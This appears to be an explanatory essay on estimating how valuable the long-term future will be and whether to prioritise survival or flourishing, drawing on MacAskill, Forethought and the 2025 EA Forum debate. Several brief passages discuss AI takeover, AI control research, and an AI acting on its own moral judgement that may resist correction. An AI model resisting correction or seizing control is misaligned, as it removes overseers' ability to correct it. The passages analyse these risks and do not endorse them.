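*How binary is longterm value*, a forum post, illustrates the same point with beta distributions, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. All the post's curves have a mean of 0.5, which comes from Toby Ord's guess for total existential risk. If every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, 10% of futures score above 0.9. The share is 20% on a U-shaped curve (both parameters at 1/2) and under 3% on a humped one (both at 2).

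### Are futures either near-best or nearly worthless?

MacAskill and Assadi use the name Dichotomy for the view that, whatever anyone does, nearly all the probability lies on futures with almost no value and futures with some very high value. They reject it, though they don't think the matter is obvious.

Nick Bostrom supported the view by suggesting that many sufficiently good civilizations would "over time asymptote to the optimal track". MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which captures objects that come close enough while the rest escape. Their counterexample is an immortal dictator, whose society could be anything from dreadful to superb, depending on what the dictator happened to want.

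Another argument for Dichotomy is that the best uses of resources may be so good that any future without them is worth almost nothing by comparison. More precisely, other uses with positive value would produce on average less than a thousandth as much value per unit of resources. The little evidence about this all comes from human experience. In one survey that MacAskill and Assadi cite, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which suggests that a few rare experiences are far more intense than the rest. But perceived brightness and loudness grow only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may work the same way.

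MacAskill and Assadi also propose a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of your life and three days of the best possible experience, followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. The three days would be better if the best possible experience were more than about 1,200 times as good as your best moments so far. They find the ten years better, or at least not clearly worse. But they remain agnostic, because people didn't evolve to be happy and other kinds of minds might have much better experiences.

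Even if the best uses are that much better, a future can realize a middling share of its attainable value when different groups divide the resources. If one group controls 30% of the galaxies and uses them perfectly, the future realizes about 30% of that value.

One reader of *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, objected that dividing resources among vast numbers of groups would make most futures nearly identical, because good and bad territories would average out. If 10,000 territories each had an independent 8% chance of perfect success and otherwise achieved nothing, about 95% of futures would have between 7.5% and 8.5% of the value of a perfect one, so the mean and the median would be almost the same.

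The scale also gives an odd result in this case. The 99.99th percentile would be only about 9% of a perfect future, so F would be about 89%, even though 92% of the territory was wasted. F is low here only if there is at least a 1 in 10,000 chance that something, such as a moral discovery everyone accepts, makes nearly all the territories succeed together.

MacAskill and Assadi's most general argument is about uncertainty. If someone gives equal credence to the 7% example and to a model where any value from 0 to 0.15 is equally likely, the mean stays near 8%. But the chance of a future worth between 0.02 and 0.15 is 43%, so the combined forecast isn't dichotomous. This assumes that a score of 1 is worth the same on both models. If the best futures were worth vastly more on the dichotomous model, the other futures would be worth little by comparison, and Dichotomy would hold.

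Another reader thought the version being argued against was too strong, and suggested a weaker one, in which most lasting changes that take civilization away from the best outcomes leave it with less than 10% of the value it could otherwise have had. This version allows for exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between a civilization that uses it well and one that doesn't.

The forum commenter's objection to extreme fragility shows how much the average depends on which of these pictures is right. Suppose someone gives 90% credence to a world so fragile that the future realizes only 10^−10 of the optimum, and 10% to a world that reaches the optimum unless a catastrophe prevents it, and so realizes 0.7 of the optimum on average. F is then about 7%, and a tenfold improvement in the fragile world changes F only in the tenth decimal place.

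MacAskill accepted the commenter's argument for worlds that go well because people converge on the right values and act on them. He rejected it for worlds that go well because the correct moral view is easy to satisfy. His reason was that fractions from different moral views can't simply be averaged.

### Breaking the estimate into parts

The usual way to make a hard estimate more manageable is to split it into conditional parts. If the paths don't overlap and together cover every surviving future,

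F = sum over paths of (chance of the path × average value on that path)

The table uses three broad paths, with illustrative ranges that don't come from any of the writers.

| Path, given survival | Chance | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| A small group takes lasting control | 20% to 50% | 0.01 to 0.04 |
| Competition decides the outcome | 10% to 30% | 0 to 0.08 |
| Many groups keep power and bargain | The remainder | 0.05 to 0.40 |

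The least favourable combination gives

0.5 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.015

and the most favourable gives

0.2 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.08 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.296

So F could be anywhere from 1.5% to about 30%. That is a twentyfold range, from inputs that many people would call too narrow.

The exercise does show that research on the bargaining path would narrow the range for F the most. If someone established that this path was worth exactly 0.15 on average, the range would shrink to between 3.5% and 12%. Learning the average values of both other paths instead (say 0.02 and 0.04) would leave it at 3% to 29%. So if two people use this table and disagree about F, they probably disagree about what bargaining can achieve. The method can't settle that disagreement, because it only combines guesses that people already have.

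Estimates that multiply a long chain of steps are more prone to error. If a great future needs six things to go right, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all six is 26%. A forecaster who puts each step at 64%, which is only a fifth too low, gets 7%. Independent errors would partly cancel, but a pessimistic forecaster is likely to be too low on every step. A chain also leaves out futures that reach a good result by another route after one step fails. Yudkowsky warns about the opposite mistake of adding up many separate success stories. One safeguard is to break the problem down in two different ways, make a direct guess as well, and find out why the answers differ.

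### Reference classes, experts and track records

A reference class is a set of similar cases that a forecaster uses to estimate how often something happens. The obvious one here is past societies. If none of n societies avoided a moral catastrophe, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next one a 1/(n + 2) chance of avoiding one. That is 4.5% for 20 societies and 0.5% for 200, and there is no good way to count independent societies. Past societies also lacked superintelligent advisers, and a society could avoid moral catastrophe and still miss most of the attainable value. Reference classes are more useful for parts of the estimate, such as how often dictators give up power or how long treaties last.

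Experts have mostly estimated the other factor, the chance of survival. MacAskill can cite a survey of AI researchers and two forecasting projects for that chance, but he relies on philosophical argument for F and admits he worries about being misled by it.

Asking a panel of experts for F directly would mix their forecasts with their moral views. It would probably be better to ask them about events that anyone could recognize, such as whether one country will control most of the world's computing power in 2050, and let readers apply their own values. An interviewer can also check the answers for consistency. For example, an expert who puts F at 5% and the chance of a mostly-great future at 20% has made a mistake, unless some futures are worse than extinction.

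Combining experts' answers again requires choosing between the mean and the median. If nine experts say 1% and one says 70%, the median is 1% and the mean is 7.9%. Surveys often report medians to limit the effect of extreme answers, but here the one optimist could be the only expert who has noticed something important.

The record of long-range forecasting gives little help, because tournaments mostly score questions that resolve within months or a few years. Anthony DiGiovanni, who also wrote the rebuttal to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, regards forecasting research as only weak evidence that intuitions about the far future are better than chance. In *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026), he suggests a test that people could run now. It would compare forecasting methods across fields where game-changing considerations have turned up at different rates, to see which methods stay accurate as such surprises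 become more common.

Near-term forecasting is more relevant if lock-in is likely to happen soon. People could then score predictions about who gained power and which treaties they signed, though not about the value of everything that followed.

### What if the evidence doesn't support a number?

In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about consequences. She illustrates one with someone who helps an old lady across the road. This slightly delays other people, which changes which children they conceive and so alters the rest of history. The effects are unlikely to cancel out in fact, but they do in expectation, because there is no more reason to think that helping her will lead to the birth of a future dictator than that walking past will.

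The difficult cases have substantial reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. For example, saving children from malaria probably affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. The value of the default future looks like such a case. Superintelligent advice is a reason to expect a high F, and people's unwillingness to follow it is a reason to expect a low one, but there is no agreed way to weigh these reasons against each other.

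Greaves explores the idea that a rational person in this position should have imprecise credences, meaning a set of probability functions instead of a single one. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) combines this with the maximality rule, on which a person should prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value according to every function in the set. At the time, the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation saved a young child's life for about $4,500 on average, while the Make-A-Wish Foundation spent about $7,500 to grant one wish to a critically ill child. Mogensen argues that someone who cares only about the total good, including long-run effects, need not prefer the Against Malaria Foundation, because the functions can assign different probabilities to those effects.

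One reply is that a rational person should settle on precise probabilities and act on them. Greaves grants that this may be right, while Mogensen thinks it understates the uncertainty. *Should you go with your best guess?* also argues against always having a best guess, because sometimes the answer is indeterminate.

Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, offers the less radical diagnosis that a person's probabilities in such cases are fragile, so further evidence or thought could easily change them a great deal. MacAskill's revisions of his own estimate fit this description well. A fragile estimate can still be the best one available to someone who has to choose today. But a bare "8%" doesn't show whether it is fragile, so whoever publishes one should also say how far it could plausibly move.

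### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Imprecise probabilities still require a list of things that could happen. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that no such list is adequate, because many important possibilities haven't occurred to anyone and the ones that have are too vague to value. For example, "misaligned AI takes over" covers both an AI that turns everything into paperclips and one that leaves humans 1% of the reachable universe. If the first outcome is worth 0 and the second 0.01, and it is equally reasonable to weight them 80 to 20 or 20 to 80, the category could be worth anything from 0.002 to 0.008.

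Everything nobody has thought of goes into a catch-all category, which is much harder to value. If this category has a 30% probability and an average value somewhere between −0.2 and 0.5, it could change F by anywhere from −6 to +15 percentage points.

A discovery can also raise the top of the scale. Suppose F is 8%, and researchers find a use of resources that would make the future ten times as good as the best one previously thought feasible. They estimate a 1% chance that civilization will adopt it. The expected value more than doubles, from 0.08 to about 0.18 in the old units, but F falls to 1.8% because the top of the scale rises from 1 to 10.

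DiGiovanni is mainly concerned with how to choose between actions. His example is AI control, research on keeping AI systems from doing serious harm even if they are misaligned. He supposes that this work changes the chance that rogue AI takes over and settles space by anywhere from −2 to +1 percentage points. The chance could rise if the work makes AI companies complacent. He made these numbers up, but he argues that nobody has grounds for a narrower range. He thinks that if an action looks good on some reasonable estimates and bad on others, concern for the total good gives no reason to take it or to avoid it.

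Some critics reply that unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they should cancel out. DiGiovanni answers that finding a new danger should change what a person expects of the dangers not yet found, so the two sides would no longer balance exactly. Others reply that people cope in daily life despite being unaware of a great deal. He answers that everyday judgments have a record of success, whereas new discoveries have repeatedly reversed conclusions about how to do the most good. Greaves and MacAskill have argued that no reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which reducing AI risk achieves almost nothing. DiGiovanni thinks they underrate the chance of making things worse.

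He is right that the evidence doesn't single out one number, and he concedes that it doesn't single out one range either. Replacing 8% with "2% to 30%" therefore only moves the guesswork to the ends of the range. Kruus argues in *Axiological Cluelessness* that we seem to be largely or completely ignorant of the long-term future's net value, which would leave even the sign of F in doubt.

### When the average doesn't exist

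Someone who assigns a precise probability to every possible future might still be unable to calculate an expected value. An expected value is meaningful only if extreme outcomes become unlikely quickly enough as they get larger. Wilkinson argues in *The unexpected value of the future* that the total value of the future may not meet this condition.

His model of the distant future consists of isolated clusters of life, each of which may die out or found new ones. The expansion of the universe eventually moves the clusters too far apart for any disaster to spread between them, and the more clusters there are, the less likely they are to all die out. If each cluster is at least as likely to found another as to die out, enormous totals of value remain surprisingly probable. These totals can be positive or negative, because the lives in the clusters might be good or bad on average.

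Wilkinson then studies a simpler distribution with the same key property, which he calls the Aquila game. The probability density of a total value v is

p(v) = a / (b + |v|^1.5)

where a and b are positive constants. Each value contributes v × p(v) to the average, which is roughly a/√v when v is large. Adding up these contributions from 0 to a large limit M gives about 2a√M. Raising the limit a hundredfold makes the sum ten times larger, so the good outcomes contribute an infinite amount. The bad outcomes contribute an infinite negative amount, and infinity minus infinity has no definite answer. No single future in the game has infinite value. The trouble is only that the probabilities fall too slowly.

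Mixing in other models doesn't help, because any chance of the Aquila game above zero, however small, leaves the overall average undefined. F then has the same problem:

F = expected value, given survival ÷ value at the 99.99th percentile

The denominator of this ratio is finite, because the chance of a total above v is about 2a/√v for large v, so some finite value marks the best 1 in 10,000 futures. Futures above that value don't raise the denominator, but they still count towards the average, and their contribution to it grows without limit as higher totals are included.

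A firm limit on resources would solve the problem even on a linear view, because the star systems within reach could then produce only a finite amount of good or harm. Wilkinson replies that we don't know such limits are absolute. Our descendants might be able to create new universes, for instance, and giving this even a tiny probability could bring the problem back.

Bounded views avoid this problem if they limit value in both directions. If every future is worth between −1 and 1, so is the average, however slowly the probabilities fall. With only a ceiling, the good outcomes would contribute a finite amount and the bad ones an infinite negative amount, so the average would be minus infinity. MacAskill and Assadi find a lower limit very implausible, because making a hellish future much bigger always seems to make it much worse. Someone who agrees with them can't use a ceiling alone to keep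 F finite.

Another solution keeps value unlimited but gives extreme outcomes less weight when comparing gambles. Wilkinson prefers to keep risk neutrality. His method ignores equally probable slices of the best and worst outcomes, averages the rest, and takes the limit of that average as the slices shrink to zero. This gives the symmetric Aquila game a value of 0, which seems right. But if good totals are even slightly more likely than bad ones, the average grows without limit as the slices shrink, so there is still no finite F.

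However, the method gives sensible results when he applies it to the difference between two prospects. It implies that saving a child's life improves the overall prospect if nothing else changes, and that it is better if future lives are more likely to be good. But the method violates Independence, one of the four conditions that the scale of fractions depends on.

Wilkinson calls his model very speculative, and one could reasonably doubt that anyone should use it. A working estimate can also guarantee a finite figure by leaving out the most extreme futures at both ends, but readers should know where the cutoff is.

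### Which claims survive?

Greaves points out that a person can judge which of two acts has the higher expected value without estimating the value of either. Comparisons between futures can work the same way. In the table of three paths, bargaining is worth at least 0.05 on average, and control by a small group is worth at most 0.04. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from small-group control to bargaining therefore raises F by between 0.1 and 3.9 percentage points, depending on which values in the table are used. Because F rises for every combination of those values, the move is an improvement under the maximality rule. If the same probability moved from small-group control to competition, F might rise by 0.7 points or fall by 0.4, so the rule would not settle whether the move was an improvement.

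The first comparison works only because those two ranges don't overlap. Someone who thinks a dictator with superintelligent advice might do very well would use a higher upper limit, and it would no longer be certain which outcome is better. DiGiovanni stresses that knowing which outcome is better doesn't show that a particular project will bring it about. A campaign to spread power more widely could fail, or provoke the coup it was meant to prevent.

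Conditional claims hold up best because they don't depend on anyone's forecast. An example is the claim that greater correlation raises F in the product-of-factors model with five factors.

The exact figures are much less secure. These methods can't distinguish an F of 5% from one of 10%, and nobody can show that F is positive to someone who thinks the value of good things has a low upper limit but the badness of bad things has no limit. Extreme estimates are easier to challenge. If no future is worse than extinction, an F of 0.1% requires at least 99.8% confidence that a surviving future won't be mostly-great. An F of 90% leaves at most about a 20% chance that a surviving future won't be mostly-great. That is hard to defend while people still disagree about whether a dictator would listen to good advice.

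## What do the estimates imply for priorities?

People deciding how to use their careers or donations need to know whether they would do more good by making survival more likely or by improving the futures in which civilization survives, which doesn't require an exact figure for Flourishing (F). MacAskill thinks the two are comparably important. He and the economist Philip Trammell give the detailed argument in Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) to the *Better Futures* essays.

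### How large are the two problems?

In their model, the future is worth S × F. Removing every risk to survival would raise S to 1, which adds (1 − S) × F. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise F to 1, which adds S × (1 − F). The relative scale of the two problems is the second gain divided by the first:

relative scale = [S / (1 − S)] × [(1 − F) / F]

| S | F | Gain from certain survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Relative scale |
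|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |

The problem with more room for improvement is the larger one. If S is 80% and F is 10%, raising F to 12.5% would do as much good as ending all risk to survival. Forethought considers relative scales from 1.9 to 9,801 reasonable and settles on about 100.

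MacAskill notes that the expected ratio could be higher than the median one because some of the possible ratios are so extreme. But an average of ratios is a poor guide to priorities. Someone who finds the first, third and fourth rows equally likely would get an average ratio of about 3,400, even though perfect flourishing would add 0.736 on average and certain survival 0.059, a difference of only about 12 times. The ratio is enormous when survival is already almost certain, because dividing by the tiny gain from making it certain raises the ratio without making work on flourishing much more valuable.

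### What would an extra dollar achieve?

A huge problem can still be a bad use of money if nobody can make progress on it, or if it already gets plenty of attention. A standard way to compare causes therefore multiplies three things:

- Scale: the value of solving 1% of the problem.
- Tractability: the percentage of the problem that people would solve with 1% more resources.
- Neglectedness: the percentage by which an extra dollar increases the resources.

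Forethought guesses that work on Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on Surviving but 10 to 100 times less tractable. These roughly cancel out, leaving Flourishing's advantage in scale, which is about 100 times. Taken literally, the guesses imply that the next dollar would do 10 to 1,000 times as much good if it went to Flourishing rather than Surviving. Forethought concludes only that Flourishing is "at least in the same ballpark". MacAskill calls tractability the strongest argument against his view and the reason he isn't confident that Flourishing should come first.

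The guesses have less dramatic implications for dividing a whole budget. If progress on each problem grows with the logarithm of the money spent, the best division funds both problems, in proportion to scale times tractability. Neglectedness doesn't affect the division, because a problem stops being neglected as people fund it. Flourishing should then get between one and ten times as much as Surviving at a relative scale of 100, and between about a third and three and a half times as much at a relative scale of 36.

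Forethought's case that improving the long-run future is neglected starts with what people would pay to stay alive. The US government values a statistical life at about $10 million. At that rate, cutting the risk of a catastrophe that kills all 340 million Americans by 0.1 percentage points is worth $3.4 trillion. Forethought doesn't expect anyone to spend that much, but it expects spending to grow as the dangers become obvious. It sees hardly any comparable demand for using distant galaxies well.

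Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025) is a written discussion on the EA Forum, a website for people trying to do as much good as possible. Two participants doubted the dollar figure. One pointed out that governments spend far more per life on air safety than on preventing disease. The other argued that officials use the figure for much smaller trade-offs, so it may not reflect what the public would pay to avoid extinction. Tyler John, a grantmaker, questioned neglectedness for a different reason. He described efforts to change the long-run future, in deliberately cynical terms, as power grabs by people with particular values, and said plenty of people already compete for power. He reasoned that the neglected projects are those that shift power only in the distant future, which few of today's rivals care about.

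The public's wish to survive also makes survival work more tractable, since it's easier to help people get what they already want. A single foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research, but rules about space or the rights of AIs need action by governments, often several at once, and may require people to act against their own interests.

Forethought replies that tractability rarely differs between problems by more than a factor of 100. If doubling the resources solves 10% of an ordinary problem, it solves 1% of a problem that is ten times less tractable. Solving 10% of the harder problem would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources. A problem 100 times less tractable than the ordinary one would need a hundred doublings for the same progress, which is more than anyone could supply. Forethought sees no sign that its proposals are that intractable.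 However, the argument assumes that the effort helps, and a project that is as likely to do harm as good has an expected tractability of zero.

MacAskill and Trammell put more weight on a precedent. A decade earlier they were very sceptical about work on AI takeover, and two small institutes were almost the only places to donate. Dozens of organisations now work on AI takeover or engineered pandemics. The precedent is encouraging, but they chose it knowing how it had turned out, and a field can grow without reducing the risk.

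### Which worlds get saved?

Preventing a catastrophe provides evidence about what the surviving world is like. *Which World Gets Saved* (Trammell 2018) gives the example of nuclear war. A successful effort to prevent one suggests that the war was a serious possibility, perhaps because people are inclined towards violence, and a violent world may have a worse future.

Forethought illustrates the effect with a world that is equally likely to be in either of two states:

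| State of the world | Risk of catastrophe | F |
|---|---|---|
| Well run | 2% | 19% |
| Badly run | 38% | 1% |

Before anyone intervenes, the average risk is 20% and the average F is 10%. Someone then learns that a catastrophe would have happened without their work. The chance that the world is badly run rises to 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.02), or 95%, so

expected F = 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%

Each percentage point of survival is therefore worth about a fifth of what it seemed. The effect is slightly larger than Forethought's figures suggest, because F is an average over surviving futures and well-run worlds survive more often, so the correct starting figure is 12%. In this example, certain survival would add 0.0038 and perfect flourishing would add 0.704, about 185 times as much. Without the correction, when S is 80% and F is 10%, perfect flourishing would add 36 times as much as certain survival.

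The size of the correction depends on the danger. An asteroid is about as likely to threaten a well-run world as a badly run one, so deflecting one gives little reason to lower F.

The correction can also go the other way. Nobody knows how much capability the best possible algorithms could get from a given amount of computation. If they could get a great deal, AI could become dangerous very quickly, which makes a takeover more likely, but people who avoided a takeover could also create more value with the same computers. If we swap the two risks in the table, so that the better future belongs to the riskier world, preventing a catastrophe would raise expected F from 10% to 18.1%. Forethought finds the first effect more convincing, because it's unclear how strongly algorithmic efficiency affects either the risk or the value, but it admits that this is debatable.

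It finds no strong argument for a similar correction to work on Flourishing. Such a correction does seem to apply to projects that prevent a particular disaster. Someone who stops a coup probably lives in a world prone to coups, whose future may be poor even without a dictator. If coups were as likely in the two states as catastrophes are in the table, expected F after a narrowly prevented coup would again be 1.9%. Work that also improves well-run worlds, such as helping people reason better, largely avoids this problem.

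### How do aliens change the comparison?

Forethought estimates about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if nobody from Earth did. In the earlier example, where aliens would otherwise use half the resources, Forethought's formula lowers F from 10% to 7.7%. With S at 80%, that raises the relative scale from 36 to 48.

The formula subtracts what Earth's descendants take from the aliens, but it seems to leave out what they lose to the aliens when the two sides split the contested resources. If aliens would have used all the same resources equally well, Earth's descendants would make no difference and F should be 0, yet the formula gives 5.3%. Counting both effects in the example, the universe is worth 0.1 with Earth's descendants and 0.05 without them, a difference of 0.05. If Earth's descendants used their three-quarters perfectly, the difference would be 0.75 +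 0.025 − 0.05, or 0.725. F is then 0.05 / 0.725, or 6.9%, and the relative scale is 54.

Aliens might also use the resources better than we would. If they realized more than 30% of the potential value of whatever they used, and Earth's descendants only 10%, settling space would make the universe worse.

Forethought sets the zero point so that a takeover by an AI that displaces good aliens doesn't count as survival, which leaves the lower F as the main effect. It also thinks another species would probably replace humans if only humans died out, which is a reason for a higher S. In Tremlett's symposium, however, Andreas Mogensen thought it reasonably plausible that no other species would develop technology like ours. In that case, an engineered pandemic would perhaps be the most important extinction risk.

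### Does a low F favour seeking power?

Forethought argues that even if most people will end up with the wrong values, it doesn't follow that the best plan is to gain as much power as possible for one's own values. It supports this by comparing a world where values don't converge with one where they do.

In the first world, the person from the earlier example has a billionth of global power, and the future is on track for a hundred-millionth of what it would be worth if they had all the power. If they spend their life multiplying their power by a hundred, that fraction rises to a millionth. In the second world, S is 80% and F is 10%. Raising the chance of survival by a thousandth of a percentage point adds 0.00001 × 0.1 = 0.000001, also a millionth. Forethought thinks a dedicated person can do better than that, so people should mostly act as if they live in the second world. It thinks a third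 case, in which humans converge with each other but not with aliens or AIs, is less likely than many people assume. If the target is narrow, shared human preferences are probably not enough to guide everyone to it.

The calculation comes out differently for people who already have a lot of power. Someone with a ten-thousandth of global power, perhaps the head of a leading AI company, could gain almost 10 percentage points of value by multiplying that power a hundredfold. Removing every risk to survival in the second world would add only 2 points. So the argument discourages ordinary people, whose ambitions hardly matter, from seeking power, but could encourage the few who are already powerful. It also assumes that the two worlds are about equally likely. Someone who thought the first was a hundred times more likely would need to do a hundred times as much good in the second.

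Forethought has other objections to seeking power. Projects that other people also want usually meet less resistance. People who didn't know which position they would occupy would choose to increase the total rather than one person's share. Those who plan to use power nobly may not do so once they have it. These objections don't rule out building influence, which abolitionists and suffragists had to do for decades.

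The product-of-factors model provides a better argument for concentrated power, as Forethought acknowledges. A single decision-maker might get everything right, while many separate decision-makers will probably get something badly wrong. Suppose there are five factors, and a ruler gets the same score on all of them, equally likely to be anything from 0 to about 0.72. That ruler averages only about 0.36 per factor but does as well on average as independent decision-makers who average 0.5. But the people most likely to seize power may score much lower, and a sole ruler has nobody to trade with.

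### What could people do?

Forethought offers a long list of possible projects and warns that many may be misguided. The main projects depend on quite different assumptions.

| Area | Examples | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on concentrated power | AI that follows the law and refuses to help with coups; several suppliers of military AI; security that restricts even senior executives | Broadly shared power leads to better futures than one ruler would, and the limits hold in a crisis |
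| AI values | Training AI to care about what is good and to improve its moral views | Trained values last as AI becomes more capable, and developers choose them well |
| Digital minds | Early work on welfare, property and voting rights | Early decisions persist, and people can tell which systems matter morally |
| Space governance | Limits on claiming resources; a fair process for dividing them | Settlement comes soon, and whoever gets there first obeys the rules |

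The two goals can conflict over what values to give AI. Developers can try to make an AI that lets people correct it, one that is unable to do serious harm, or one that wants to do good. A low F makes the last option more attractive. If people stay in charge, such an AI could give better advice, and if it took over, it might leave people a flourishing society on Earth and do something worthwhile elsewhere. But an AI that acts on its own moral judgement may resist correction, which increases the risk of losing control. Companies also have a reason not to build such an AI, because they prefer predictable and uncontroversial answers.

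Forethought thinks a good method for revising moral views is easier to achieve than the correct views. An AI with a slightly wrong method may still correct itself, while one with slightly wrong values will probably try to keep them.

The rights of digital minds involve a similar conflict. Companies have a financial reason to train AIs not to ask for rights, so their silence would be weak evidence that they don't need any. Yet giving AIs too many rights too early could make it easier for them to take control.

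Space governance may offer the easiest opportunities, because few specialists work on it and a clause in a new treaty might meet little opposition. Rules about asteroid mining could set precedents for whole star systems. Rapid, unrestricted expansion within the solar system could also give one country enough energy to dominate its rivals without a war.

Countries outside the United States can help keep power spread out. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan are essential to the supply chain for advanced chips, which would give them bargaining power while AI companies are short of chips. A larger role in chip production or more data centres of their own would strengthen their position.

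Some projects serve both goals. A war or pandemic that kills billions is much more likely than one that kills everyone. It could also destroy democracies and leave the survivors less trusting and open-minded, so preventing it may raise F as well as S.

Other projects raise one factor and lower the other. MacAskill and Assadi imagine that a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to 0%, but permanently reduce the value of civilization by 5% through authoritarian control and a loss of diversity. They split a project's impact into two parts:

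impact = change in survival chance × old value + new survival chance × change in value

If the future's value given survival would be 1 without the world government, the government's impact is 0.01 × 1 + 1 × (−0.05), or −0.04. Someone who considered only survival would still support it. Given the 0.05 loss in value, it would be worthwhile only if it removed a risk above 5%.

### The case against, and the 2025 debate

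The EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* took place in March 2025, before MacAskill published his essays. Participants debated whether the next person or dollar would do more good by reducing the chance of extinction or by improving futures in which we survive.

Many of the doubts were about tractability. Davidmanheim (2025), in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, argued that long-term trajectories are too complex, and evidence about how to change them too scarce, for this work to match efforts to reduce existential risk. One voter explaining their choice in *Discussion Thread* pointed out that the visions people had of the future a century ago would probably appal us now. Most moral views, by contrast, recommend preventing extinction.

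In Tremlett's symposium, Mogensen asked whether improvements to values and institutions would last. Extinction is permanent, but later generations can undo these improvements, so he suspected that the case for prioritizing them depends on an early lock-in. MacAskill replied that lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction, whereas Mogensen's instinct was that extinction is at least as likely. The disagreement matters because people today can't capture any of the huge potential value of Flourishing unless their improvements last.

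Even if work done now would have lasting effects, it might be better to leave it to wiser successors. Forethought accepts that some issues will come up only after AI has begun to advance very fast, when AI researchers could do far more work on them. Early efforts might then be irrelevant or have unpredictable effects. Forethought says the expected value of early work can often remain high even after a 90% discount. But the discount accounts for wasted effort better than for harmful effort, such as a treaty that blocks a better one later.

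The best reason to act early is that some opportunities disappear, for instance once someone has claimed the resources in space. Donors who would rather wait could save their money until AI systems are good enough at researching long-term strategy, then pay for that research. In August 2025, Forethought judged that new work on Flourishing looked comparatively better if AGI was at least three years away, since new fields take years to produce results. More than one of those three years has now passed.

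Some voters thought the future would be bad on balance. If they are right, making survival more likely makes the expected outcome worse. With S at 80% and F at −5%, the future is worth −0.04, and making survival certain would lower it to −0.05. Raising F would still help. Someone unsure whether F is positive therefore has a reason to prefer work on Flourishing, provided they can tell which changes are improvements. One voter asked why people who expect a bad future don't try to increase the risk of extinction. Another answered that this would be hard without breaking good rules against lying and killing.

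Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, reached the same priority without expecting a bad future. He sees no benefit in creating people for their own sake, so he thinks preventing extinction mainly helps the billions who would otherwise die. The future could contain vastly more beings, and if they will exist anyway, he wants their lives to go well. MacAskill objected that almost anything we do changes who will exist, so we wouldn't be benefiting those particular beings. St Jules granted this but replied that it can still be better for a happier person to exist in place of a less happy one, even if adding a person isn't better.

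Participants also disagreed widely about the risk of extinction. The organisers defined it as the end of all Earth-originating intelligent life, so it might not count as extinction if an AI killed every human but survived itself. On that definition, Moorhouse put the chance this century at much less than 1%. MacAskill gave a 1% to 5% chance of passing a point of no return. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI, doubted that AI successors would matter morally and put the risk at about 90% without a moratorium. If F is 10%, a 90% risk makes the two problems equal in scale, while a 1% risk makes Flourishing 891 times larger.

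Voters placed themselves on a scale from disagreement to agreement, and *Best of*, the forum's round-up, published the final result as a picture. The result is hard to interpret because people were answering different questions. One voter counted most work on AI takeover as improving the future rather than preventing extinction, since the AI would survive. Another thought this definition of extinction was so far from ordinary usage that they ignored it. MacAskill wrote *Clarifying “Extinction”* to sort out the confusion, and a reply pointed out that realistic projects often serve several of these aims at once.

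### Replies and funding since the debate

The argument has since persuaded some people, including Bentham's Bulldog, who wrote in *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* (2026) that MacAskill's series had dramatically changed his mind about the best thing to do. He now works for Forethought, so he isn't a neutral judge. The Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* is more hostile. It cites Karl Popper's criticism of thinkers who expect a powerful intellectual method to settle questions about human affairs that people have to work out for themselves. This criticism counts against treating a relative scale of 36 as an instruction. It has less force against proposals to spread power or delay decisions, because these leave more for other people to work out.

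Funders have put some money into related work. *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* describes a Freedom Track with $2 million to $4 million for 2026, partly to preserve self-governing territories that can try different approaches to regulating technology. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which runs the round, offers another $2 million to $4 million for using AI to empower disadvantaged people, and warns that AI could concentrate wealth and power. Much of this money could go to projects with mainly near-term benefits, so it is only weak evidence that donors have accepted the case for Flourishing. MacAskill and Trammell had expected Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, not to fund many of the areas they recommend, which would make smaller donors more important.

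Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) described plans for 2026, including safeguards against power grabs at AI companies, deals with AIs that might otherwise try to take over, and work on space policy with Toby Ord. Forethought also planned to study how much moral diversity matters and whether liberal democracy is enough to reach a near-best future. The answers could change which projects look worthwhile, since several of its proposals assume that spreading power more widely makes the future better.
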